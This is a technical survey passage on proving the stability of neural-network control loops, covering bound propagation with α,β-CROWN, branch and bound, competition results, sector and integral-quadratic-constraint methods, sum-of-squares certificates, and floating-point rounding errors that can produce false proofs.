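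The solver cannot represent the sines and cosines in their plants exactly, so, like Wu and colleagues, they use linear bounds on the plant's equations in each cell. The computed maximum may therefore be higher than the true one. A negative maximum still proves that V falls, but a positive one may come from either a real counterexample or loose bounds. The engineer can find out which by putting the returned state into the original equations. This ambiguity doesn't arise if the plant is linear or a ReLU network.

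The encoding also allows a quadratic Lyapunov function V, but this makes the problem non-convex and generally harder. Running times can change abruptly. On the path-tracking task, joint training and verification of a PLNet took 45 to 50 seconds for four settings of its upper stretching limit ν, but 867 seconds for the loosest setting, which needed a second round.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli establish invariance without the box-and-sublevel condition. They require V to fall throughout the box, then find a larger box that contains every possible next state. Let c* be the smallest value of V in the gap between the two boxes. A trajectory that starts with V below c* stays in the inner box, because V would have to rise for it to enter the gap. The argument is valid, but it requires V to fall even in corners of the box outside the certified set.

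### Bound propagation

The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, computes guaranteed bounds instead of exact maxima. Each bound takes little computation, so the program can compute millions of them.

The simplest bounds are intervals. On 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1, the term 0.5x lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.2. So x⁺ is at most 0.7. Subtracting the smallest possible x gives

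x⁺ − x ≤ 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2,

which is inconclusive. The true maximum is −0.25. The interval calculation is so far off because it combines the largest x⁺, which occurs at x = 1, with the smallest x, which is 0.5.

α,β-CROWN avoids this by using bounds that still contain x. For an input z between l < 0 and h > 0, the ReLU lies below the straight line that joins its two endpoints and above any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1:

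αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l).

In the example, the upper line is (0.2/0.35)(z + 0.15). Substituting z = 0.7x − 0.5 turns this into 0.4x − 0.2, so

x⁺ ≤ 0.5x + 0.4x − 0.2 = 0.9x − 0.2.

Then x⁺ − x ≤ −0.1x − 0.2, which is at most −0.25 on this interval. This bound proves the decrease and is exact here. Allowing a to be a fraction in the mixed-integer encoding gives the same upper line.

The method works even better on the full range from 0 to 2, where z runs from −0.5 to 0.9, the upper line becomes 0.45x, and x⁺ ≤ 0.95x. Since x⁺ is also at least 0.5x, a single calculation proves the reactor's required 5% decay for every starting temperature from 150 to 170 °C. The other half follows by symmetry. With intervals, proving any decrease from 0.01 to 2 would take at least 14 pieces, and no finite number of pieces would extend the proof to zero.

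For a deeper network, the program works backwards from the output. It replaces each operation with a linear upper or lower bound, depending on the sign of the operation's coefficient, until only the state variables remain. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. To get the limits l and h for a neuron's input, the program applies the same procedure to the part of the network before that neuron. It can then tune the slopes α to tighten the result.

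The method works for any operation that has linear bounds, including tanh, sine, multiplication and division. Li and colleagues can therefore put the plant, the controller and V into one calculation. For a continuous-time plant, the program adds the chain-rule steps that compute ∇V and bounds those too. It also accepts scripts written for dReal once their import line is changed.

In continuous time, multiplication is the difficult operation because the decrease condition contains the product ∇V(x)·f(x). If two factors range over intervals of widths w and v, the best linear lower bound on their product can be too low by wv/4. For example, if both factors lie between −1 and 1, the bound can be −1 where the product is zero.

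### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box and checks each piece separately. For the small loop, suppose the verifier has only interval bounds and splits the range at 0.75. Both pieces then pass. On 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.75, x⁺ is at most 0.4, so x⁺ − x ≤ −0.1. On 0.75 ≤ x ≤ 1, x⁺ is at most 0.7, so x⁺ − x ≤ −0.05.

Splitting a region into smaller pieces tightens the bounds on each piece. It can also fix whether a neuron is active. On a piece above 0.75, for example, the ReLU is always active, so its linear bound is exact. The verifier splits only the pieces that have not yet passed, so most of the computation goes to areas where the condition is nearly violated. It can halve the longest side of a piece, but halving the side along which the linear bound changes most is often more effective.

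In practice, α,β-CROWN first looks for a counterexample with the kind of gradient search used in training, since finding one makes further work unnecessary. It then computes bounds for the whole box. If these are inconclusive, it splits the box into pieces, processes tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor, and keeps searching for counterexamples in the unresolved pieces. It returns "verified" when no unresolved pieces are left, "falsified" when it finds a counterexample, and "unknown" when it runs out of time.

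If the decrease condition holds with some margin everywhere in the region, the program will eventually prove it by splitting the region into small enough pieces. If the condition holds with equality at some state, the program may keep splitting around that state until it reaches its time limit.

### Measured speed

Li and colleagues compared dReal with α,β-CROWN on trained controllers in continuous time. The path-tracking and pendulum tasks each have two versions, one with looser actuator limits and one with tighter limits.

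| System (state variables) | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 39,265 s | 3.9 s | 9,966 |
| Pendulum, weak motor (2) | 1,709 s | 3.9 s | 434 |
| Pendulum, strong motor (2) | 1,480 s | 3.6 s | 406 |
| Frictionless mass (2) | 359 s | 3.0 s | 120 |
| Path tracking, narrow steering (2) | 142 s | 3.7 s | 39 |
| Path tracking, wide steering (2) | 114 s | 3.8 s | 30 |
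| Cart-pole (4) | no answer | 76,443 s | – |
| Planar quadrotor (6), invariance only | – | 209,504 s | – |

They describe the speed-up as 40 to 10,000 times, although the smallest ratio in their measurements is 30. The α,β-CROWN times for two-variable systems hardly differ, which suggests they are mostly start-up time. If so, the ratios understate the difference in actual calculation time.

In the last two rows, the cart-pole took 21 hours to check, about 20,000 times as long as the pendulum. The planar quadrotor took 58 hours, even though Li and colleagues checked only the thin band of states with V between 0.2 and 0.20001. Checking that band is enough to prove invariance but not convergence.

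*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports the annual competition's results on a Lyapunov benchmark based on the planar quadrotor. The benchmark has six inputs, 275 parameters and 80 problems. In each problem, the tool must determine whether the Lyapunov condition holds in a randomly chosen ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 within the time limit, proving the condition for 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, and the results include no other tool, so they don't show how competing tools would have done.

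The benchmark attracted more interest the next year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists it in the regular track, which was for benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. The 80 problems had a combined time limit of 0.6 hours, or about 27 seconds each, and eight of the thirteen competing tools attempted them. These included the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

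The competition problems, which have a time limit of 27 seconds, are much easier than the planar quadrotor problem that took 58 hours, because a small ReLU network trained to imitate the quadrotor replaces its equations of motion. The verifier has no sines to bound and no gradient to multiply by a velocity. But a proof for this benchmark applies to the network, and extending it to the quadrotor's own equations would require a bound on the difference between the network and those equations.

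The 2025 competition also had 12 problems about neural certificates meant to keep a system within its limits, for control tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN solved all 12, CORA solved 11 and gave one wrong answer, NeuralSAT solved 10, and PyRAT solved 8. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on the same approach, linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. The α,β-CROWN team also reported a new technique for discarding parts of a piece where no counterexample can exist. On neural Lyapunov functions, it can cut the size of the problem and the running time by more than half.

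### Why the cost grows so steeply

The number of pieces tends to multiply with every added state variable. Shi and colleagues needed 29 million boxes for the planar quadrotor, which is equivalent to dividing each of its six dimensions into about 17 or 18 intervals. The same resolution would take about 300 boxes for two variables, 94,000 for four and 8 × 10¹⁴ for twelve. These comparisons are rough because branch and bound doesn't split evenly, but going from six variables to twelve multiplies the number of boxes by about 30 million, which is more than a faster computer can make up for.

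Equations with more variables are usually also longer and contain more products, so the bounds are looser and the region must be divided into smaller pieces. Anything else that can vary, such as an observer's estimation errors or independent disturbances, also adds dimensions.

A large number of inputs does not by itself prevent verification. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 problems about image classifiers with 3,072 inputs and millions of parameters. Those problems allow only tiny changes to each pixel, which keeps many neurons either always active or always inactive. But a Lyapunov proof has to cover the whole operating region, across which the behavior of the plant and the controller varies widely.

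Engineers can make networks faster to verify by changing how they train them. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, a planar quadrotor model trained on bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. A verifier can also split on whether individual neurons are active instead of splitting the state space. The number of cases then depends on how many neurons are still undecided, so this helps if the network is small or most of its neurons are settled.

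### What each answer means for the engineer

If the verifier returns "verified", the engineer can state that every trajectory of the model that starts in the box with V < ρ converges to the equilibrium. This assumes that V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and that the controller's output at the equilibrium is the command that holds the system there. If the proof left out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, the claim must be weaker. With the thresholds c₁ and c₂, for example, the engineer can claim only that trajectories reach the set V ≤ c₁ and stay there.

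The certified set may also leave out some of the required starting states, because training can shrink it. If ρ were zero, the set would be empty and every state would pass the check. The engineer must therefore also prove that V < ρ at every required starting state. For the reactor, this means showing that x² < 4.1 whenever |x| ≤ 2, which the same verifier can check.

A proof also depends on the verifier being correct, and rounding errors or programming mistakes can produce false proofs. Kaulen and colleagues included 50 problems with counterexamples, some deliberately hidden from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18.

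When the verifier returns "falsified", it also returns a state that the engineer can check by hand in the equations. If the violation is real and not a rounding error, this V does not prove the claim with the chosen ρ and κ, but the loop may still be stable. If ρ were 5 in the small loop, the verifier could return x = 2.1, where one step reduces V to 92.5% of its previous value and the condition allows at most 91%. Trajectories from 2.1 still converge, as they do from anywhere below 2.5. A simulation from the returned state can show whether the controller has a problem there. If the trajectory diverges or settles somewhere else, retraining V alone will not help. If it converges, a smaller ρ or κ, or a different V, may be enough.

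An "unknown" result supports no claim about the loop in either direction. The condition may be true but take too much computation to prove, or it may fail at a state that the search missed. The engineer can allow more time, reduce ρ or retrain with a larger margin. The engineer can also check where the unresolved pieces lie. If they cluster around the equilibrium, excluding a small sublevel set may allow a proof of practical stability. If they lie along the edge of the certified set, a slightly smaller ρ may be enough.

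## Proving stability of an existing controller with sector bounds and convex optimisation

Branch and bound proves the decrease condition on one piece of the region at a time. In an older approach, control engineers cover the whole region in one calculation. They leave the trained network unchanged, replace each nonlinear element with an inequality it always satisfies, and look for a Lyapunov function that decreases along every trajectory the inequalities allow.

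### Bounding the controller between two lines

A function φ lies in the *sector* [α, β] if its graph lies between the lines αv and βv. As a formula,

(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0 for every v.

ReLU and tanh both lie in the sector [0, 1]. A *local* sector needs to hold only over a limited range of v, so the lines can be closer together. For example, tanh lies in the sector [0.76, 1] when v is between −1 and 1.

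In the small loop, write the command as u = −w, where w = clip(0.7x, −0.5, 0.5). The ratio w/x is the controller's gain. It is 0.7 near zero and 0.5/|x| beyond |x| = 0.714, so it drops to 0.25 at |x| = 2. On |x| ≤ 2 the controller therefore lies in the sector [0.25, 0.7], and

x⁺/x = 1.2 − w/x

lies between 0.5 and 0.95. The deviation shrinks by at least 5% per step and never leaves the range, so every trajectory converges. This argument uses only the two slopes. It therefore proves stability for any controller in the sector, even one whose gain jumps around from step to step.

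Over all x, the lower slope is 0, because a command of 0.5 is negligible compared with a very large deviation. The ratio x⁺/x can then get arbitrarily close to 1.2, so the proof fails, as it must, because the loop diverges when |x| exceeds 2.5. This is why sector proofs for unstable plants with limited actuators are local. On |x| ≤ r, for r above 0.714, the ratio is at most 1.2 − 0.5/r, which is below 1 exactly when r is below 2.5. In this one-dimensional loop, the sector bound therefore recovers the full region of attraction.

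### From a picture to a matrix inequality

In the 1960s, Zames and others turned sector bounds into a graphical test called the *circle criterion*. The engineer plots the frequency response of the linear part as a curve in the complex plane. The sector [α, β] defines a disc whose diameter runs from −1/α to −1/β. The loop is stable for every nonlinearity in the sector if the curve stays clear of the disc and circles it anticlockwise once for each unstable mode of the linear part.

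For the small plant, the curve is a circle that crosses the real axis at −5 and −0.45. The sector [0.25, 0.7] gives a disc from −4 to −1.43, which lies inside the curve. Since the plant has one unstable mode, the loop passes the test. If the lower slope fell to 0.2, the disc would touch the curve at −5.

A picture works for a single nonlinearity, but a network has one for each neuron. The algebraic version of the test extends to many neurons. Take V = x² and add a multiple λ ≥ 0 of the sector inequality to the change in V. The engineer then needs

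V(x⁺) − V(x) + λ(w − 0.25x)(0.7x − w) < 0

for all x and w that are not both zero. The real controller never makes the added term negative, so if the inequality holds, V must fall. With λ = 4, the left-hand side equals

−3(w − 0.233x)² − 0.0967x²,

apart from rounding. V therefore falls by at least 9.6% per step, close to the 9.75% found earlier. With a lower slope of 0, no λ works. At w = 0 the added term vanishes whatever λ is, which leaves +0.44x².

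The left-hand side is quadratic in x and w, so its coefficients form a symmetric matrix, which the condition requires to be negative definite. The matrix entries depend linearly on λ and, for a general V = xᵀPx, on the entries of P. Engineers call such a condition a *linear matrix inequality*. *Semidefinite programming* optimises a linear objective subject to such inequalities. The problem is convex, meaning any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum as training can.

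*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) considers networks whose neurons can depend on each other's outputs. The stability condition is a linear matrix inequality, and therefore convex, if the controller and the decay rate are fixed. Optimising the controller as well makes the problem non-convex.

### One bound per neuron

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, applied this idea to networks with several layers. They first separate the activation functions from everything linear. Let v be the list of all neuron inputs and w the list of all neuron outputs. Then u and v are linear in x, w and a constant, and the only nonlinear relation left is w = φ(v). For the small network,

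v₁ = 0.7x + 0.5, v₂ = 0.7x − 0.5, u = −w₁ + w₂ + 0.5.

Each neuron gets its own local sector, centred on its value at the equilibrium, and its own multiplier. With Δ for deviations from the equilibrium, the condition becomes

V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0.

This is again a linear matrix inequality, now in P and all the λᵢ. Further matrix inequalities keep the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 inside the range where the local sectors hold. The ellipsoid is then forward invariant and lies inside the region of attraction.

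The engineer chooses the range of inputs to the first layer, and interval arithmetic gives the ranges for the later layers. A wider range allows a larger ellipsoid but loosens the sectors. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of ranges and keeping the best result.

Bounding the neurons separately can make the certified region much smaller than the true one. In the small loop on |x| ≤ 2, the first neuron lies in the sector [0.36, 1] and the second in [0, 0.64]. In the real network, the first neuron has a ratio of 1 whenever x is positive, and the second has a ratio of 0 whenever x is negative. The separate bounds don't capture this, so they allow ratios of 0.36 and 0.64 at the same time. The controller's gain would then be 0.7 × (0.36 − 0.64) = −0.2, which pushes the state outwards, and the proof fails. The largest region these bounds can certify is |x| < 1.11, less than half the true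 region.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on two controllers trained by reinforcement learning, each with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. One balances an inverted pendulum with a torque limit of 0.7 newton metres. Gravity makes the pendulum nonlinear, so they wrote sin θ as θ minus a remainder and put a sector bound on the remainder. For angles up to 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees, the remainder lies between 0 and 0.087θ. They treated the torque limit the same way and certified an ellipse of angles and speeds within that range.

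The other controller steers a car travelling at 28 metres per second, with four state variables and a steering limit of 30 degrees. The proof also covers unmodelled actuator dynamics with a gain of up to 0.1. Yin and colleagues added this uncertainty only for the proof, after training the controller.

### Using slopes and memory

A sector bound lets a neuron behave like a different gain at every step. A real neuron applies the same function each time, and for ReLU and tanh the slope of that function is always between 0 and 1. This *slope bound* links consecutive steps:

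(wₖ − wₖ₋₁)[(vₖ − vₖ₋₁) − (wₖ − wₖ₋₁)] ≥ 0.

Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer provided a common framework for such facts in 1997. An *integral quadratic constraint* requires a quadratic expression in the linearly filtered input and output of a component to have a non-negative sum over time, or a non-negative integral in continuous time. A sector bound is the simplest case, with no filter. Other constraints describe time delays or unmodelled dynamics, so the same matrix inequality can cover both an uncertain plant and a neural controller.

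When Yin and colleagues added the slope bound to the car example, the determinant of P⁻¹ rose from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The region's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself, as they describe it. The region was therefore about 1.85 times as large, or 17% wider in each of four directions. The slope bound also makes the optimisation problem much larger, because the filter stores a value for each neuron. With four state variables and 64 neurons, P grows from 10 unknown entries to 2,346.

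The slope bound above is a special case of the *Zames–Falb multipliers*, which compare a neuron's behaviour over many steps. George Zames and Peter Falb introduced them in 1968 for any function with a limited slope. ReLU has additional properties that tanh lacks:

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w(w − v) = 0.

The last equation means that w is either 0 or v, and the inequalities select the larger. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds constraints from these properties for a loop with one ReLU, and proves that these constraints include all the Zames–Falb constraints for slopes between 0 and 1.

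*Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) then extended the method to any number of neurons. One new constraint is that for two neurons i and j, the products wᵢwⱼ and wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ) can't be negative, even if the values come from different steps. The example is a small recurrent network with two ReLUs. The results are upper bounds on its gain from disturbance to output, so smaller is better. Solve times are in brackets.

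| What the proof uses | Current step only | Current and three past steps |
|---|---|---|
| Slope between 0 and 1 | 14.22 (0.39 s) | 1.698 (0.76 s) |
| Properties of ReLU | 4.017 (0.46 s) | 1.136 (1.34 s) |

The system is the same in all four cases, so its true gain is at most 1.136 and the crudest bound is at least 12 times too high. An error that large could make a stable loop fail the small-gain test.

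Their example has no biases, which limits what it shows about controllers. Without biases, doubling the state of a ReLU loop doubles every signal in it, so local stability implies global stability. A ReLU controller without biases also cannot level off at an actuator limit. The small loop's network levels off only because it has biases of ±0.5.

### Exact descriptions and sums of squares

The three ReLU conditions describe the function exactly, because only one w satisfies them for each v. A set defined by polynomial equations and inequalities is called *semialgebraic*, and a ReLU network connected to a polynomial plant can be written as one such set without approximation. Korda used this description in the 2021 paper that also contains the undecidability result. For the small network, this description keeps the link between the two neurons, which is lost when each neuron is bounded by its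 own sector.

The inequalities to prove now involve polynomials of higher degree. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is hard in general, but a polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative. The calculation with λ = 4 ended this way, with V's decrease written as two squares plus a term that the sector bound keeps non-negative. *Sum-of-squares programming* automates the search for such a form. It writes the polynomial as mᵀQm, where m is a list of products of the variables and Q is a matrix that must be positive semidefinite. Finding Q is a semidefinite program. Each inequality in the network's description gets a multiplier that is a sum of squares, and each equation gets a multiplier that can be any polynomial.

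Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) extend this method in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification…*. No polynomial equation describes tanh, so they propose a replacement, cx/√(1 + c²x²), which has a similar shape and can be described exactly. They also cover recurrent equilibrium networks and allow V to depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state, so that V can change shape where a ReLU switches.

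This freedom can produce false proofs. Detailleur and colleagues give the example of the unstable loop x⁺ = 2x with the function V = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5. V is never negative, and it falls at every step from |x| ≤ 0.5, except at the equilibrium x = 0. But V has a local maximum there, so it falls because the state is moving away from the equilibrium. Earlier methods avoided this problem by allowing only functions such as xᵀPx. Detailleur and colleagues instead require the region to be forward invariant, and prove that V must then have its minimum at the equilibrium.

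Searching for the Lyapunov function V and the certified region together is not a convex problem, so the method starts with a small ellipsoid from the linearised loop and alternates between two steps. One step fixes the region's shape and increases its size, and the other fixes some of the multipliers and changes the shape. The certified region never shrinks from one step to the next.

They give two examples:

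- **A mass on a spring with a damper.** The controller is a smooth version of the small loop's network, made of two softened ReLUs, and its command levels off at ±1. A Lyapunov function of degree four proves stability from every starting state. A global proof is possible because the spring and damper are stable without control.
- **An unstable plant with two state variables.** A network with two layers of five ReLUs imitates a model-predictive controller, and two more ReLUs clip its command. No controller can recover once the second variable reaches 2 in magnitude. After seven iterations, the certified region extends to roughly 0.9 along each axis. It is smaller than the region where the model-predictive controller itself has a solution, but it also contains some states outside that region.

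The matrices grow quickly with the size of the problem. The second example has two state variables, 12 neurons and one command, each at the current and the next step, which makes 30 variables. A full certificate of degree six would need a matrix with 5,456 rows, so Detailleur and colleagues used only some of the terms. They report that earlier work with this kind of description handled several hundred neurons, but they still consider large semidefinite programs an obstacle. Neither they nor Yin and colleagues give solve times.

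### Keeping close to a reference loop

A certified region shows that trajectories converge but gives little information about how they get there. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) compares the neural loop with a reference loop that engineers already trust. The reference loop has a classical controller and an exact model of the plant, while the neural loop includes the uncertainty. Both start from the same state, so the difference between them starts at zero.

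An earlier version by Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023), *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, explains how to remove the network from the calculation. Let π be the network, π* the reference controller, y the neural loop's output and ŷ the reference output. The difference between the two commands is

π(y) − π*(ŷ) = [π(y) − π(ŷ)] + [π(ŷ) − π*(ŷ)].

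By the mean value theorem, the first bracket equals a slope of the network times y − ŷ, so it acts like a gain that varies within known limits. The second bracket is the network's imitation error along the reference trajectory. The theorem requires a differentiable network, so it applies directly to tanh networks but not to ReLU networks.

Integral quadratic constraints and a Lyapunov argument then give two guaranteed bounds. With d for the disturbance and x̂ for the reference state,

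‖y − ŷ‖ < γ√(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²) and max |y − ŷ| < σ√(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²).

The first limits the total deviation over time, and the second the largest deviation at any moment. Zenati and Aouf apply the method to a one-joint robot arm and a lander descending through an atmosphere.

Suppose the small loop's reference is the same controller with an unlimited actuator. Starting from 2, the reference state goes to 1, 0.5 and 0.25, while the real state goes to 1.9, 1.78 and 1.636. The gap reaches 1.386, or almost 14 °C in the reactor, although both loops converge. This behaviour is compatible with a stability certificate, but a keep-close bound has to include the gap. The reference must therefore stay within the plant's limits, because otherwise even the best controller will seem to perform badly.

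### What the method costs and where it helps

These proofs cover every behaviour that the inequalities allow, so they can fail even if the real loop is stable. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025), which uses related constraints on activation functions, also accepts this conservatism to obtain linear matrix inequalities. Detailleur and colleagues point out that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even for a network with a single neuron, so a test that always runs quickly must miss some stable loops unless P = NP.

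A failed search is also less informative than a counterexample from a verifier. If the solver finds no P, the engineer doesn't learn whether the controller fails from some starting state, or which one. Engineers usually respond by shrinking the region, adding constraints on the neurons, or letting V have a higher degree. The last two make the matrices larger.

With a quadratic V, the computation required by sector methods grows with the size of the matrices, which depends on the number of state variables plus the number of neurons. Unlike branch and bound, these methods don't require dividing the state space into boxes. They therefore suit a small network controlling a nearly linear plant with many state variables, while bound propagation is better suited to a large network controlling a pendulum. Strongly nonlinear plants are difficult for sector methods because each sine or product needs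 its own bound, and these bounds loosen as the region grows.

The method is most attractive when the controller is already finished, perhaps because it came from a supplier or has passed other tests. The engineer needs the weights but doesn't have to change them, and can add a delay or an actuator error to the proof without starting again.

The resulting certificate is also easy to check. For the small loop, it consists of P = 1, λ = 4 and two slopes, which a reviewer can check on paper. For a larger network, another program can rebuild the matrix from the weights and test whether it is negative definite, without relying on the solver that found P. That check must allow for the solver's numerical tolerance, but it is much simpler than repeating a search over millions of boxes.

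## Numerical errors that can invalidate a proof

Lyapunov's theorem is about real numbers, but the programs that check its conditions use rounded ones. The certified controller then runs on another processor, which may round differently. Many proofs also treat the plant as moving in steps, although it moves continuously. Numerical analysis provides bounds on all of these errors. Most are much smaller than the errors in the model of the plant's physics, but the decrease condition depends on the sign of a number that is close to zero near the equilibrium, so even a small error can change the sign and invalidate the proof.

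### Rounding inside the verifier

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so rounding can change the result of each operation by a small fraction. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives the largest such fraction as 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.05%) for 16-bit numbers, 2⁻²⁴ (6 × 10⁻⁸) for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁵³ (10⁻¹⁶) for 64-bit numbers. Errors this small can matter when a verifier subtracts two nearly equal values of the Lyapunov function V. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.00006 apart, so if V is about 1,000 before and after a step, a verifier working in 32 bits can't reliably tell whether V fell by 0.00001.

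Interval arithmetic with *outward rounding* prevents false proofs of this kind. The program stores two numbers for each quantity and always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. With three significant digits, for example, ⅓ becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. Multiplying by 3 and rounding outward again gives 0.999 to 1.01, which contains the exact answer. If the upper end of the interval for V(x⁺) − V(x) is negative, the exact difference is also negative, so V falls.

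Not every verifier works this way, and accounts of α,β-CROWN differ. Murray lists it among the tools that assume exact arithmetic in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) write in *No Soundness in the Real World* that earlier CROWN-family verifiers bound the exact network correctly because they evaluate their final formulas with interval arithmetic. An engineer should therefore check what the version in use does, or require a decrease well above any plausible rounding error.

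Exact fractions avoid rounding but can be very slow. For one image classifier, calculating bounds on the norms of the weight matrices in exact fractions took tens of hours. Murray calculated bounds in 19.5 seconds using 64-bit numbers and keeping track of the rounding error, and the two sets of bounds agreed to about ten digits.

### Solver tolerances

A semidefinite solver improves its answer step by step and stops when the constraints hold to within a tolerance, such as 10⁻⁸. This tolerance does not affect the small loop's certificate in the previous section, because its numbers are short decimals and can be checked exactly. With λ = 4 and slopes of 0.25 and 0.7, the matrix that must be negative definite has diagonal entries of −0.26 and −3 and off-diagonal entries of 0.7. The diagonal entries are negative and the determinant, 0.78 − 0.49 = 0.29, is positive, so the matrix is negative definite.

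The solver's tolerance matters when the region is close to the largest that can be proved. A lower slope of 0.2 corresponds to the region |x| ≤ 2.5 and makes the determinant exactly zero. Reducing the slope to 0.2 − 10⁻⁹ extends the region slightly beyond 2.5, into states from which the loop diverges. The matrix then has a positive eigenvalue of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would still accept it. Engineers who ask for the largest possible region push the solver towards this limit.

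The usual remedy is to ask the solver for a slightly smaller region, round its P and multipliers to fractions, and recheck the matrix in exact arithmetic. Sum-of-squares proofs need one more step, because the polynomial and the solver's expression mᵀQm agree only approximately. This difference can be written as a small correction to Q. If the smallest eigenvalue of Q is larger than this correction, the corrected matrix is still positive semidefinite and the proof is exact.

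dReal's tolerance δ can cause false alarms but not false proofs, because it only relaxes the search for a counterexample. A smaller δ reduces the number of false alarms. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos set it to a millionth of the spacing of their training grid, or about 10⁻⁷.

A tolerance that lets V increase by a small amount weakens the claim. In an introductory example, Li and colleagues ask α,β-CROWN to prove that V(x⁺) − V(x) is below a small positive number, 10⁻⁶ in their code. With V = x², the small loop would pass this test even if its controller did nothing for |x| below 0.0015 and small deviations grew by 20% per step. If the verifier proves V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + 10⁻⁶, the engineer can conclude that V eventually settles at or below 10⁻⁶/κ, which is called practical stability.

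### The deployed network

Formulas that are equal in exact arithmetic can give different results on a processor, as the small loop's clip formula and its two-neuron network do. The network adds 0.5 to 0.7x and later subtracts it again. In 16-bit arithmetic, the next number above 0.5 is 0.50049, so when x is positive and below about 0.00035, the processor rounds 0.7x + 0.5 to 0.5 and the network's command is zero. The clip formula doesn't lose these small values of x, because floating-point numbers are closely spaced near zero. In the reactor, the range with zero command is only 0.0035 °C wide, but strictly speaking the 16-bit network doesn't make the loop asymptotically stable.

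Larger biases increase the rounding error. In exact arithmetic, ReLU(0.7x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000 equals 0.7x for any deviation x the reactor could have. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the result is 0.7x rounded to a multiple of 0.0625.

Murray used this effect to obtain false certificates from a formally verified tool that checks image classifiers in exact arithmetic. After Murray added biases of a million to a digit classifier and cancelled them in the next layer, its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The tool certified that small changes would not alter the classification of 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a permitted change that did alter the classification in 32-bit arithmetic. On two other classifiers, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false.

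For the same classifiers without the added biases, Murray found false certificates only for changes between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce networks with tiny rounding errors, but a proof in exact arithmetic doesn't check their size. Jia and Rinard had already demonstrated false proofs from two verifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020).

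The order of operations can also change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the first addition loses the 1, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both give 1. The order in which a computer adds up a neuron's inputs can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs it handles at once. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish *theoretical soundness*, correctly bounding the exact network, from *practical soundness*, bounding whatever the deployed network may output. They prove that interval bounds calculated in one order can exclude a result that another order produces. None of the verifiers they tested was practically sound.

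They have no general remedy, but they note that bound propagation is practically sound if the deployed calculation is deterministic and the verifier copies its order of operations, precision and rounding. Embedded controllers suit this approach because they often run fixed code on one known processor.

Alternatively, the engineer can bound the difference between the exact and deployed networks. Let Dₖ be the largest possible error after layer k. Murray's bound has the form

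Dₖ = gₖDₖ₋₁ + eₖ,

where gₖ is roughly the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, and eₖ is the rounding error added in the layer. For a neuron with 64 inputs, the relative rounding error in its sum is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic, measured against the sum of the absolute values of the terms. In 16-bit arithmetic it can reach 3%. The theory covers ReLU but not tanh, because computing tanh adds rounding errors of its own. The engineer can then treat the final error as a disturbance to the command and check that V still falls.

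A more direct approach is to verify the program that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that standard file formats for networks don't specify the implementation in enough detail, so the few existing studies write the network out as a program, usually in C. Software verifiers then check the program, but Murray reports that they still handle only small networks. Tests on the target processor also help, but they can't cover every input.

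### Quantised commands

Many embedded processors use *fixed-point* numbers, which are evenly spaced, because fixed-point arithmetic needs less hardware and energy than floating-point arithmetic. Actuators and their converters may also accept only a limited set of commands. Converting a controller to a coarser set of numbers is called *quantisation*.

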